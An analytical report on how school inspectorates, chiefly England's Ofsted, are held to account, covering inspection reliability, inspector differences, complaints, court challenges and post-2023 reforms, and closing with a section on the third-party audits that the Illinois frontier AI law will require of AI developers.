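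An inspectorate can reduce these problems by also visiting a random sample of the schools that pass the screening. Suppose 1,000 schools pass, and inspectors visit 50 of them at random and find that three are failing. They can estimate that the screening missed about 60 failing schools, though with so small a sample the true number could easily be half or twice that. Every school would also have some reason to expect a visit.

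### When England stopped visiting its best schools

England exempted its top-rated schools from routine inspection from 2012 to 2020. When Ofsted resumed inspecting them, only 17% of the first schools to get a full inspection kept the top grade, though luck in the original grades and changed standards probably explain some of the downgrades.

Ordinary change over time is another reason. These schools had waited more than 13 years on average, and a school can change its head and most of its teachers in that time. If one top-rated school in 20 lost its grade each year even with regular visits, about half would have lost it after 13 years. For only 17% to keep the grade, about one in eight would have to lose it each year, or about 42% at each inspection under a four-year cycle. To tell whether the exemption made things worse, we would need to know what share of top-rated schools lost the grade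 at each inspection while visits were still routine.

The 17% may make the exemption look better than it was, because some of the schools that declined most may have lost their top grade before 2020, in an inspection prompted by concerns, and dropped out of the comparison. But the exemption also gave schools below the top grade a reason to aim for it, and the figures don't capture any improvement that followed.

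A better test would use Allen and Burgess's approach to compare later exam results at schools that narrowly earned the top grade with results at schools that narrowly missed it and could still expect routine visits.

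## How consistent are inspectors' judgements?

A small Ofsted study suggests that two inspectors who visit an ordinary good school on the same day usually reach the same verdict. But the study did not test failing grades, where a mistake does the most harm. Larger data sets suggest that a school's grade depends partly on who leads the inspection. Grades contain some information about teaching that test results lack, but most are poor predictors of how a school will do several years later.

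### Agreement without accuracy

If an inspectorate graded schools only on whether their written policies were complete, two inspectors would nearly always reach the same judgement on the same evidence, because they would be checking the same list. The grade would be highly reliable in that sense, but it would have almost no validity as a measure of teaching, because a school with perfect policies can still teach badly.

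A grade can't be very valid without being fairly reliable. If two inspectors often give the same school different grades, at least one of them is often wrong.

Making inspection more reliable can make it less valid. Ofsted accepted in *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019) that inspectors would agree more if they only asked a standard list of yes-or-no questions, but thought this a poor way to judge education. *The strengths and limitations of using quantitative data to inform school inspections* (2024) argues that relying on exam data should make inspectors more consistent, but that most available measures also reflect things other than school quality.

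### Two inspectors in one school

The best direct test of reliability is Ofsted's *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017). It used short inspections, which were one-day visits to schools already graded "good". The inspector decided only whether the school was still good, might now be outstanding, or needed a closer look because the evidence was insufficient. Either of the last two decisions turned the visit into a full inspection.

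For the study, a second inspector examined the school on the same day. Both inspectors attended the opening meeting with the school's leaders, but only the lead inspector took part in the discussion. They were then supposed to work separately, and each emailed a verdict to Ofsted's regional office before they compared their findings.

The two inspectors agreed in 22 of 24 schools, or 92%. Some agreement was likely by chance, because both inspectors thought that more than half of the schools were still good. If they had handed out the same mix of verdicts at random, they would have agreed about 45% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

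kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.92 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Ofsted used a version that counts bigger disagreements more heavily and got 0.795. It had treated anything above 0.7 as high, based largely on research into how consistently examiners mark long exam answers.

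In one of the two disagreements, both inspectors had read the same self-evaluation and sat in the same meeting. But the lead inspector thought the school's leaders were so strong that the school might be outstanding, while the other inspector wasn't sure it was still good. A full inspection judged it good. At the other school, the two inspectors had spoken to different people, and only one had met the chair of governors.

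The study covered only 24 schools, so the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from 74% to 98%. Ofsted had wanted about 80 schools but arranged only 54 visits. Heads opted out of eight, regional offices cancelled 17, often because they had no second inspector to spare, and five more fell through for other reasons. The schools were not volunteers in the usual sense, but heads could still affect which schools took part. Those who opted out often blamed a clash with national tests, though some may have done so because they expected a difficult visit.

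The design also made agreement easier. Inspectors started by presuming that the school was still good and heard the same opening account from its leaders. Independent observers attended four of the visits. At one of these, the inspectors worked side by side and discussed their decision before making it, but Ofsted still included that school in its results.

Two inspectors can agree that a school needs a full inspection without agreeing on its grade. In eight schools, both inspectors wanted more evidence, and full inspections then found two of them good, three in need of improvement and three failing. The study didn't record whether each inspector would have chosen those grades independently.

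The results may not hold for other schools or inspectors, because all the schools were primaries with 250 to 500 pupils and all the inspectors were permanent Ofsted staff. Schools Week's *Ofsted reform should focus on inspection reliability first* criticises Ofsted for never repeating the exercise and says that no research had tested the reliability of "inadequate" grades.

Evidence on judgements of single lessons is mixed. Ofsted's report cites a 1998 study in which two inspectors watching the same lesson generally agreed. But Schools Week's *Ofsted's worrying reliability findings won't comfort heads who get the call* reports that classroom observers disagree in up to half of cases. A verdict on a whole school should be more reliable than one on a single lesson, because errors in many separate observations partly cancel out. The 2017 study fits this, since the inspectors' views differed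 more in the morning than at the end of the day.

### Does the grade depend on who comes?

Researchers can also check whether some kinds of inspector give lower grades than others. Christian Bokhove, John Jerrim and Sam Sims compared men with women, and permanent inspectors with freelancers, across nearly 28,000 inspections between 2011 and 2019. They explain the results in the University of Southampton's *FAQs for Are some school inspectors more lenient than others?* (2023). Freelancers are paid by the day and often have another job, such as running a school.

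The table shows how often primary schools got a bad outcome. For full inspections, this means either of the two lowest grades. For short inspections, it generally means the inspector had concerns and called for a full inspection. The short-inspection figures, from FFT Education Datalab's *How do inspector characteristics link to short school inspection outcomes* (2023), adjust for differences between schools.

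| Lead inspector | Bad outcome, full inspection (%) | Bad outcome, short inspection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 36.4 | 12.1 |
| Man | 33.1 | 9.6 |
| Permanent | 44 | 13.1 |
| Freelance | 32 | 8.8 |

FFT Education Datalab's *Do Ofsted inspection outcomes differ between male and female inspectors?* (2023) found a small gap between the grades that male and female inspectors gave primary schools. The men and women inspected similar schools, and adjusting for the remaining differences hardly changed the result. The relative gap was larger for failing grades, which women gave in 5.9% of inspections and men in 4.5%. The evidence for secondary schools was inconclusive, partly because there were far fewer inspections to compare.

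The gap between permanent and freelance inspectors is bigger but harder to interpret, because Ofsted sends its permanent staff to more difficult schools. FFT Education Datalab's *How do Ofsted inspection judgements vary between OIs and HMIs?* (2023) reports that adjusting for exam results, absence and previous grades narrowed the gap without closing it. Some of the remaining gap may reflect things the researchers couldn't observe, such as complaints from parents or child protection concerns. They suspect the real difference is a little smaller than their estimate.

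Inspectors' experience made no detectable difference to the grades they gave, nor did working outside their home region. Larger teams tended to give lower grades, though Ofsted may send larger teams to schools it is worried about.

Some of these differences can add up. FFT Education Datalab's *What is the joint impact of all the characteristics of Ofsted inspectors* (2023) compares the harshest and most lenient combinations of inspector characteristics for primary schools. A permanent female inspector working with one colleague had a 49% chance of giving one of the two lowest grades, compared with 32% for a freelance man working alone. For a failing grade, the chances were 13% and 3%. These estimates adjust for known differences between schools, but the comparison is deliberately extreme, and the same doubts apply about which inspectors are sent to which schools.

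The researchers don't call these differences bias, because Ofsted asks inspectors to use professional judgement, and inspectors may sincerely disagree about what matters in a school. This is fair to the inspectors, but a school can still get a lower grade than another inspector would have given it.

Comparing group averages also can't show how much individual inspectors differ. Two freelance men may differ from each other far more than the average for men differs from the average for women. Experienced inspectors are about as strict as new ones on average, but they may be more or less consistent.

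How consistent inspectors need to be depends on the consequences of the grade. In *A response to Ofsted's work with schools inquiry*, Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims told MPs that some inconsistency between "good" and "outstanding" may be tolerable, but that reliability has to be very high for the failing grade, "inadequate", because a headteacher can lose their job over it. They also found the largest relative differences between inspectors at this grade.

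### Do pupils and parents see what inspectors see?

Hussain tested whether grades are valid by comparing them with survey answers that inspectors had never seen. The survey asked 14-year-olds how likely their teachers were to keep order, deal with pupils who broke rules, make pupils work to their full capacity, and set, check and mark homework. It also asked parents how satisfied they were with discipline, feedback and their child's progress.

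Grades partly reflect test results, so they could match the survey answers without adding any information beyond those results. Hussain therefore compared schools with similar test results, shares of poor pupils and other characteristics, and adjusted for each pupil's earlier scores and family background.

The grades were still linked to what pupils and parents reported, according to Hussain in Education Next. A school two grades higher, such as "outstanding" instead of "satisfactory", scored 0.21 standard deviations (SD) higher in pupils' reports of teaching. A school 50 percentile points higher in the national ranking of test results scored only 0.15 SD higher. Parents' satisfaction was 0.17 SD higher at a school two grades higher, and it had no statistically significant link to test results once Hussain accounted for the grade.

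Inspectors gave "good" or "outstanding" grades to about a quarter of the schools whose test results were in the bottom quarter, so they were not just repeating those results. The survey suggests that such judgements often had some basis.

The relationship is still modest. A difference of 0.21 SD would move a pupil's rating of the teaching from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Some of the match could also come from the published grade, if reading a good report made parents more inclined to be satisfied. Pupils can say whether teachers set and mark homework, but they may not know whether the curriculum is good.

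### Grades go out of date

A parent choosing a school needs to know what it will be like in future, which is harder for a grade to show. FFT Education Datalab's *Are Ofsted inspections helpful for choosing secondary schools?* (2023) considers a parent who chose a school in October 2013 for a child starting in September 2014. Across 2,538 secondary schools, the latest report was on average 1,040 days old when the child started, and half of the heads in charge at the time of the inspection had left by then. If nobody inspected the school again, the report would be more than seven years old by the time the child sat GCSEs.

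*How useful are Ofsted inspection judgements for informing secondary school choice?* (Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims, 2023) found that pupils at schools with better inspection grades went on to get better results, but mostly because those schools admitted pupils who were already doing well. After adjustment for intake and for the exam results that parents could already see, there was no detectable difference in pupils' later results between schools graded "good", "requires improvement" and "inadequate". An "outstanding" grade predicted better results, by 0.1 SD, but only if the inspection was less than five years old.

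The lower three grades also did not predict how parents would later rate behaviour, and no grade predicted how satisfied parents would be. This seems to conflict with Hussain's results, but the age of the grades may explain much of the difference, since grades were more closely related to pupils' progress when the inspection was less than two years old.

Sophie von Stumm and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by following individual pupils. ACAMH's *How useful are Ofsted ratings for predicting educational outcomes and wellbeing* reports their finding that a secondary school's grade accounted for 4% of the variation in pupils' results at 16, and 1% after adjusting for earlier attainment and family background. Pupils in the same school differ so much that even a perfect measure of school quality would leave most of the variation unexplained, so the small percentages don't show that the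 grades were inaccurate.

A grade can also lose its predictive value because inspection works. If a failing school improves, as Hussain found many did, its old grade no longer describes it. Bokhove and colleagues suggest that when schools with different lower grades later turn out alike, this may be a sign of success. They also point out that an inspectorate can't easily use one visit both to change a school and to tell parents what it will be like in five years.

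More frequent inspections would keep grades more up to date but would take much more work. At the time of the research, Ofsted inspected 88% of schools only once every five years. Inspecting those schools every two years would take two and a half times as many inspections.

### One grade or several?

A single grade is easy to understand and compare. When Ofsted simplified how it presented its reports in an earlier reform, parents' choice of school changed considerably. But a single grade hides a school's strengths and weaknesses, and a lot can depend on which side of a grade boundary the school falls.

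A detailed report can show a parent that a school teaches well but handles bullying badly, and show the head what to fix. It also requires more judgements, each of which could be wrong. If two inspectors agreed on each of six areas 90% of the time, and their disagreements were unrelated, they would agree on all six only 53% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because an inspector who is harsh on teaching may also be harsh on leadership.

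When inspectors disagree about a grade, it usually matters less if the school receives six grades than if it receives only one. The exception is when a single grade is enough to trigger sanctions, as "urgent improvement" generally is in England.

England scrapped single-word judgements in September 2024, after a head teacher's death turned many people against them. Until new report cards arrived in November 2025, schools got four separate grades but no overall one. The separate grades often added little information. Schools Week's *More schools get positive Ofsted scores after headline grades ditched* found that 62% of schools received the same grade in all four areas, and that the grades for education and leadership matched in 90% of cases.

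The report cards were supposed to give a more varied picture. By March 2026, the share of schools at the "expected standard" or better ranged from 70% for achievement to 95% for personal development and wellbeing, according to Ofsted's *State-funded schools inspections and outcomes as at 31 March 2026* (2026). But Tes' *Revealed* (2026) found that only 5% of schools had grades showing both strengths and weaknesses.

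Perhaps most schools really are about equally good in every area, since a capable head can improve teaching, behaviour and attendance together. Or inspectors may form one overall impression that affects every grade. Ofsted could test this by having different inspectors grade different areas of the same school without conferring. If the grades still moved together, overall impressions would be a less likely explanation.

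### What the 2026 evaluations measured

The evaluations of report cards published in late 2026 mostly concern people's experience of inspection. In October, Ofsted (2026) announced that independent research had found most education providers generally positive about the new inspections. Richards and Norris, former inspectors who have campaigned for a different system, object in *An Alternative Interim Report on School Inspection* that the research drew on only 253 responses from schools and did not separate primary from secondary schools.

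Chantler-Hicks (2026) reports in *New Ofsted framework has increased workload, say inspectors* that about half of full-time inspectors thought inspection quality had improved, while three in five said their burden had grown. Even if a school finds an inspection fair and respectful and the inspector thinks it thorough, another team might have given different grades.

Differences in grades don't necessarily mean that inspectors are inconsistent. *'Considerable' regional differences in Ofsted performance* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that grades differ substantially between regions. Chantler-Hicks reports that, in over 3,000 inspections from the first year, schools with more disadvantaged pupils were more likely to get lower grades for achievement and for attendance and behaviour. But schools themselves differ between regions, and poorer pupils have lower average results and attendance. To separate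 these differences from differences between inspectors, researchers would need to compare very similar schools or have two teams grade the same one.

The new standards leave inspectors plenty of room to disagree. For a school to meet the expected standard for achievement, its pupils must on the whole achieve well, and their test results should "typically" reflect this. Ofsted says inspectors decide whether the results reflect the learning they have seen, taking the school's circumstances into account. Considering circumstances could make the grade more valid for a school whose pupils face unusual difficulties, but two inspectors may make different allowances for the same difficulties.

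Ofsted has planned more "shadow inspections" to test consistency. Researchers quoted in Schools Week's *Ofsted plans more shadow inspections to test consistency* welcomed them as a start but called them "a low bar", likely to reveal only major inconsistencies. They compared this to catching two referees who disagree about a player three yards offside. They want Ofsted to publish the results and would ideally have an independent organisation oversee the work.

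## Who holds school inspectorates to account?

Many bodies can criticise England's Ofsted, but only a court can quash one of its reports. Complaints sometimes change the wording of a report but hardly ever the grade. The fastest recent reforms to Ofsted followed a head teacher's death. Parliament and the state auditor mostly see how many inspections Ofsted completes, and nobody regularly checks whether those inspections improve schools.

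Ofsted is a non-ministerial government department, so no minister runs it and its chief inspector answers to Parliament for its spending. The education ministry still has a lot of influence over it. The ministry negotiates Ofsted's budget with the Treasury and can order extra inspections, according to the National Audit Office's *Ofsted's inspection of schools* (2018). It also decides what happens to schools that fail inspection.

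### What the auditors found

The National Audit Office, which examines government spending on behalf of Parliament, estimated that Ofsted spent £44 million on 6,079 school inspections in 2017-18, or about £7,200 each. It found that Ofsted did not know whether its inspections were meeting its aim of raising standards and improving children's lives. Until Ofsted had better information, it could not show that the inspections were value for money.

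Ofsted mostly measured its own activity. It completed 65% of its planned inspections in 2015-16 and 94% two years later. It had clearly got better at carrying out its programme, but these figures don't measure whether pupils learned more. They also counted one-day visits to good schools as well as full two-day inspections. The National Audit Office warned that the short visits gave less assurance and left less time to discuss improvements. An inspectorate can therefore complete more inspections by making them shorter and less useful.

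Improved grades are also an unreliable measure of an inspectorate's effect. Ofsted said that 96% of the "inadequate" schools it inspected in 2022/23 got a better grade, according to the House of Commons Education Committee's *Ofsted's work with schools* (2024). But Ofsted awarded both the old grade and the new one, and some schools would have recovered without an inspection.

Amanda Spielman, then chief inspector, argued in *HMCI responds to National Audit Office report* that Ofsted is only one influence on schools, which makes its impact hard to judge. This is true of national trends, since exam results also depend on funding, teachers and much else. But Hussain and others avoided this problem by comparing schools inspected at different times. Ofsted decides the order of its visits, so it could make such comparisons much easier by randomising the order among schools due in the same year.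 Outside researchers could then compare pupils' results at schools visited early with results at schools still waiting. This would cost very little, though the comparison would not measure the effect of expecting a visit.

In 2018 Ofsted agreed new measures of its performance, including the share of parents who found it a valuable source of information and the share of teachers who saw it as a force for improvement. These opinions are worth knowing, but they can shift without any change in what pupils learn.

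Auditors are much better at correcting the activity figures themselves. Ofsted had reported that it was meeting its legal duty to reinspect schools within five years. The National Audit Office found that Ofsted had missed the deadline for 43 of about 17,500 schools. In 32 of these cases, Ofsted had wrongly treated a school that had expanded or merged as a new one. Spielman wrote to the education secretary to correct the record, and the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that follows up such audits, criticised Ofsted for misinforming Parliament, as Wired-Gov's *Clear shortcomings in Ofsted's performance* reports.

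That correction was worthwhile, but it concerned 0.2% of schools. Parliament could catch the error because the law sets a deadline, and anyone with the dates can check whether it was met. There is no equivalent target for what pupils should gain from an inspection.

### "Volume trumps quality"

Targets like these affect how inspectors work. In the *Independent learning review for Ofsted by Dame Christine Gilbert* (2024), inspectors repeatedly complained that "volume trumps quality". Some described working 13 or 14 hours on the first day, 10 of them in the school and the rest writing. Most of the school inspectors Gilbert spoke to had received no feedback on their inspections since their probationary year. Ofsted had deliberately made its eight regions compete with one another, particularly over completing the required number of inspections.

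Funding cuts explain part of this. Ofsted's budget in 2024 was 29% lower in real terms than in 2009/10, while the law still required it to visit every school on time. An organisation that must make a fixed number of visits with less money has to cut back on something nobody counts, such as training or time with the school.

The emphasis on the number of inspections has continued despite the criticism. Schools Week's account of Ofsted's annual report listed first the finding that Ofsted fell 8% short of its internal target for school inspections in 2024-25 (Chantler-Hicks, in *Missed inspection targets and 5 more findings from Ofsted's annual report*). A year later, Ofsted's *Annual report and accounts 2025–26* (2026) reported that it had inspected every school it had promised to and met almost all its legal targets. Madhya Pradesh relied on similar evidence when it expanded its ineffective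 school programme.

### Who decides a complaint?

A school that disputes its grade must first take the dispute to Ofsted itself. Under the procedure in force in 2023, it could object to the draft report, then make a formal complaint, then ask other Ofsted staff to review how their colleagues had handled the complaint. It had to complete these steps before going to an outside adjudicator, the Independent Complaints Adjudication Service for Ofsted (ICASO). ICASO looked at whether Ofsted had handled the complaint properly but could not consider the grade.

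Schools complained about 310 inspections in 2017-18, 5% of the total, and Ofsted upheld about a third of the complaints at least in part. It changed no grades as a result of complaints that year or in the two years before. Ofsted saw this as a good sign about its inspections and its internal checks. Those checks do catch some mistakes. In 2016-17 they changed the overall grade in 17 inspections, about one in 420.

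But the fact that no grades were changed is weak evidence that they were right, because complaint handlers could not always reconsider them. In one 2017 case, the official who answered a school's complaint wrote that she had "no mandate to consider the inspection judgments".

The figures have not changed much since:

- In 2022-23 Ofsted upheld some part of 23% of the complaints it closed across all the services it inspects. It changed five overall grades, two of them for schools, according to the House of Commons Education Committee. It altered many more reports, 78 according to Tes' *Sharp rise in Ofsted reports changed after school complaints*.
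- In 2024-25 there were 310 complaints about 8,030 school inspections and other activities, as Schools Week reported. Tes put the share at least partly upheld at more than one in four.
- In 2025-26 there were 220 complaints about 4,640 inspection activities, according to Education Business' *Ofsted releases first annual report since new framework*. That is again close to 5%.

The number of complaints understates how many schools feel wronged. In the auditors' survey, fewer than half of the heads who thought their result unfair had complained. Of those who complained, 85% were dissatisfied with the outcome, though people who lose a complaint are rarely happy with the procedure.

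Outside adjudication adds little accountability. The Independent Complaints Adjudication Service for Ofsted (ICASO) considered 18 cases in one year and found that Ofsted had followed its own procedure in 14. Its recommendations do not bind Ofsted. One head told MPs that ICASO had upheld his school's complaint and recommended a new inspection, but that Ofsted had refused to carry it out. Complainants can finally go to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which received 13 complaints about Ofsted in 2024-25 and accepted none for detailed investigation, according to its *Office for Standards in Education, Children's Services and Skills (Ofsted)*.

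Schools also struggle to argue against evidence they can't see. Spielman told MPs that publishing inspectors' notes would reveal personal details, especially from conversations with parents. That is a good reason to black out names. Ofsted told an earlier committee in 2015 that it did this when people asked for the evidence.

Even a perfect complaints process would correct only the grades that are too harsh, because a school with an undeserved good grade has no reason to complain, and its pupils' parents probably don't know that the grade is wrong. If 50 grades are too harsh and 50 are too generous, and complaints correct half of the harsh ones, 25 harsh grades and all 50 generous ones remain. To find both kinds of error, somebody has to recheck a random sample of inspections.

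### Going to court

Durand Academy, in south London, was the school whose complaint met with "no mandate". *Ofsted v Durand Academy* (Lord Justice Hamblen, 2018) describes how hard the school had tried to change the verdict.

Ofsted inspected Durand in late 2016, judged it "inadequate" and recommended special measures. The trust that ran the school answered the draft report with 31 pages of objections. Ofsted replied with 26 pages and made a few minor amendments. The trust also complained formally, and Ofsted passed the complaint to the staff who were already checking the draft, who confirmed the verdict. Ofsted responded separately to the complaint in March 2017, upholding one element and finding two places where the report should change. A later internal review examined only whether Ofsted had followed its complaints policy.

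By then the trust had gone to court, arguing that the verdict was irrational and the complaints process unfair. A judge temporarily blocked publication of the report. The High Court then quashed the report, ruling that the process was unfair because the school had no effective way to challenge it.

Ofsted appealed and won. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2018) states that schools facing special measures could not use the complaints process to challenge a judgement once the report was final. But the judges unanimously held that the whole procedure was fair, because these schools got extra protection before the report was finalised. They could comment on the draft, and senior Ofsted staff had to check the evidence and authorise the judgement.

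Neither court decided whether Durand deserved its grade. The High Court found the process unfair, so it did not need to rule on the claim of irrationality, and the appeal did not cover that claim. A court considering it would have asked only whether a reasonable inspector could have given that grade, which is much easier to show than that the grade was right.

Court cases are also slow. The Court of Appeal ruled two years after the inspection. By then, the education secretary had ended the trust's funding agreement and another trust was running a school on the site. Courts can protect a school's right to be heard, but few schools could rely on them to save their leaders' jobs.

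### After the death of Ruth Perry

Ofsted inspected Caversham Primary School in Reading in November 2022. The school had held the top grade and, because of the exemption for such schools, had not been inspected for 13 years. Inspectors judged it "inadequate" over child protection. Its head teacher, Ruth Perry, took her own life in January 2023, before Ofsted published the report.

An inquest concluded in December 2023 that a school inspection had contributed to Ruth Perry's death. In *Ruth Perry*, the coroner, Heidi Connor (2023), found that parts of the inspection had lacked "fairness, respect and sensitivity", but stressed that the focus should be on the system and not on any individual inspector. The legal test was whether the inspection had contributed more than minimally to the death, and it was not Connor's job to decide whether the grade was right.

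When a coroner thinks that other people could die in similar circumstances, the law requires the coroner to send a report to those who could prevent it. Connor's report raised seven concerns with Ofsted and the education ministry. One was that an otherwise good school with child protection problems it could quickly fix got the same label as a school that was dreadful in every way. Ofsted also had almost no training or published policy on what to do when a school leader became distressed. Heads had no clear way to raise a concern that the lead inspector could not resolve, and confidentiality rules could leave them afraid to discuss a bad result while they waited for the inspection report.

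Such a report legally requires only a reply within 56 days. Yet Ofsted answered each concern and acted quickly. Its later reply to MPs (Ofsted, 2024) lists a policy on pausing inspections, mental health training that every inspector had to complete before inspecting from April 2024, and a promise to return quickly to schools that had failed only on child protection, so that they could improve their grade before the government stepped in. Ofsted judged Caversham "good" seven months after the inspection.

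Headteachers, unions and auditors had criticised the complaints process for years with much less effect than the coroner. She had no more power than they did, but she had heard the evidence in public and her findings were hard to dismiss. Public attention also made inaction harder to defend. Inquests can't provide routine oversight, because a coroner becomes involved only after someone has died and examines only the events around that death.

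The full consequences of the reforms are not yet known. Schools Week reported in March 2026 that one inspection in 12 was being deferred or paused under a new policy. These delays may spare people serious distress, and they may also give some schools more time to prepare.

### Can an inspectorate review itself?

Connor was also concerned that Ofsted had not reviewed its own response to the death. Ofsted then commissioned a review from Christine Gilbert, who had been its chief inspector from 2006 to 2011. She found the initial response "defensive and complacent". One member of Ofsted's board told her that the response seemed to start from the premise that Ofsted had done nothing wrong.

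Most of the board had learned about the case from the media. Gilbert traced this partly to the board's lack of power. The board sets priorities and monitors the chief inspector's performance, but it cannot appoint or dismiss them and does not control the budget. In practice, each chief inspector had largely decided how much the board could do.

Gilbert had good access to staff and published some very uncomfortable findings, so a review that an inspectorate commissions of itself can still be critical. But Ofsted set the terms of reference, which excluded the judgements made at Caversham. Gilbert also did not examine whether the evidence behind inspection grades was sound.

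Ofsted's own surveys show why outsiders need to ask some of the questions about inspection. In 2022-23, 92% of inspected schools agreed that their inspection would help them improve. Independent researchers whom Ofsted hired in 2024 heard much more about stress, anxiety and inconsistency. The two groups answered different questions, but schools in the first survey were also sending their answers to the organisation that had just graded them and would grade them again. Gilbert recommended that an independent body run that survey. Some Ofsted inspectors also avoided criticising their training because they believed the feedback forms were not anonymous.

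Inspectorates can also review one another. Most European inspectorates belong to the Standing International Conference of Inspectorates, through which they compare methods. Foreign inspectors know the work well enough to notice a weak interview or a badly supported grade, and their careers don't depend on the host. However, they come by invitation and can't order changes. They may also share their hosts' belief that inspection works, which makes them better suited to improving inspectors' methods than to asking whether a country needs so many inspections.

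### What MPs can and can't get done

The House of Commons Education Committee received nearly 300 written submissions for its 2024 inquiry. The submissions identify the problems well but are a poor guide to how common each one is, because people with grievances are more likely to write to MPs. The committee could question the chief inspector and the schools minister about these problems in public.

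The committee wanted the government to replace the single overall grade. It also asked Ofsted to let schools that complain see the evidence. It asked Ofsted to publish complaint figures for each type of provider, separating complaints about inspectors' conduct from those about their judgements. It urged Ofsted and the ministry to consider an independent body that could investigate grades.

MPs can't compel Ofsted or the government to follow their recommendations. Ofsted turned down a proposal for an independent study of why experienced inspectors leave, saying that it already knew the reasons and that the study would waste public money. In 2011, an earlier committee recommended that the government split Ofsted into separate inspectorates for education and children's social care, but Ofsted still inspects both.

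Repeated calls for reform sometimes succeed. The National Audit Office suggested in 2018 that the government consider letting Ofsted inspect the trusts that run groups of academies, and the MPs pressed for it in 2024. Parliament passed the necessary law in April 2026, and the powers take effect in 2027. The single overall grade was abolished much more quickly, less than two years after Perry's death.

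Ofsted's governance has also changed. BBC News' *Ofsted complacent after head's death, says review* reports that the chief inspector, Martyn Oliver, accepted most of Gilbert's findings. Ofsted now publishes regular progress reports on its promises, called the *Big Listen action monitoring reports*. Gilbert became chair of the board in September 2025, and a new governance framework followed in October. The board also has several new members. The House of Commons record of a hearing shows that MPs questioned Gilbert and Oliver together and returned to the coroner's concerns.

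Gilbert knows the organisation's weaknesses unusually well, but as chair she is now partly responsible for fixing them, so someone else will have to judge whether she has succeeded.

The complaints process has changed less. Staff from the region that carried out an inspection no longer investigate complaints about it, headteachers can phone a senior inspector during the visit, and schools can take complaints to the adjudicator sooner. But Gilbert's review had also called for independent oversight "with the power to re-open inspection judgements". In July 2026 Ofsted reported only that its chair was leading work on how to include more external oversight.

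### Sweden and the Netherlands

Sweden's inspectorate mainly checks whether schools comply with the Education Act, which is a narrower job than Ofsted's. In a 2015 review of Swedish schools, the OECD urged the inspectorate to move from administrative compliance towards responsibility for improvement.

A legal focus does make inspectors easier to hold to account in one respect. If they order a school to provide a service that the law requires, a court can check what the law says and whether the school provided it. A court would find it much harder to check whether a school's teaching is "strong". But an inspectorate can be right about every breach of the law without improving pupils' learning. Until Norgren's study, nobody had checked whether the Swedish inspectorate's visits improved learning.

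The Netherlands did better on this point, because its inspectorate's random sample of schools let Luginbuhl and colleagues test the effect of visits. The result did not flatter the inspectorate, but the English auditors could not find this sort of evidence at Ofsted. The Dutch sample also shows that an inspectorate can let researchers test its effect without giving anyone power over its verdicts.

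### Independence from whom?

Inspectorates have good reasons to resist some kinds of accountability. A minister who has promised better schools wants inspectors to report improvement, and schools want good grades. If either could easily overturn a verdict, inspectors would learn to avoid unwelcome ones, and parents would lose a reliable source of information.

Inspectors told Gilbert that some school leaders were using the new complaints arrangements to put pressure on them. Others worried about the extra scrutiny they faced when they thought a school was failing on child protection. Gilbert warned Ofsted not to let this discourage inspectors from making the right decision to keep children safe.

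Ofsted may also be less independent of ministers than it looks. In 2018 the Public Accounts Committee was disappointed that Spielman seemed reluctant to speak about wider problems in the school system. *If Ofsted wants to change, it must assert its independence* (Jones, 2024) argues that the chief inspector should use the calls for reform to reassert that Ofsted reports to Parliament, not the education ministry.

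Ofsted awards the grades but ministers decide what follows from them, and this division causes its own problems. Spielman argued unsuccessfully against forcing schools with repeated low grades to become academies, and Ofsted then took much of the blame for the resulting fear. When a committee of MPs asked about the regional officials who make such decisions, the schools minister replied that they answer to the education secretary, whom MPs can question. The committee did not think this was enough. When a head loses their job after a bad inspection, Ofsted may therefore blame the policy while the ministry cites the grade.

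An inspectorate can be independent without having the final say on whether its verdicts were sound, because independence mainly requires that ministers and inspected schools can't dictate those verdicts. An outside panel of experienced inspectors could have the power to examine the evidence and order a fresh inspection by a different team, but not to set the grade itself. To avoid pushing grades upwards, the panel would need to examine some randomly chosen good verdicts as well as the bad ones that schools complain about.

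## What outside audits do AI developers face, and what have the first ones found?

No US law yet requires frontier AI developers to let outsiders audit how they manage catastrophic risks. Illinois will require these audits from 2028, but each developer will choose and pay its own auditor and can black out parts of the report before the state sees it. The reviews published so far were voluntary. In one, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the developer Anthropic that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited.

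### Which companies Illinois will cover

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning. They must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates.

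A smaller company that trains an equally powerful model still has to publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need an audit.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that California and New York already had similar transparency laws, neither of which requires an audit. The Illinois Act takes effect in January 2027, and its audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028. A company that crosses the size threshold after that date has 90 days to comply.

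The Act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time would fall outside this definition.

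### What the auditor checks

From 2028 each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

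The Act doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be or which safeguards are good enough. Suppose one company promises to add safeguards to any model that scores above 20% on a test of bioweapons knowledge, then releases one that scores 22% and has none. A second company sets its threshold at 60% and releases a model that has no safeguards and scores 50%. The auditor would have to report the first company for breaking its own rule, while the second, with the riskier model, could get a clean report. The public could at least compare the two thresholds, because both frameworks are published.

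The audit also covers some duties beyond the framework. A large developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and by default it must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

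The Act limits the audit to the section that contains these duties, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering all of the developer's obligations under the Act. The rules on reporting incidents to the state within 72 hours and on protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor need not check compliance with them.

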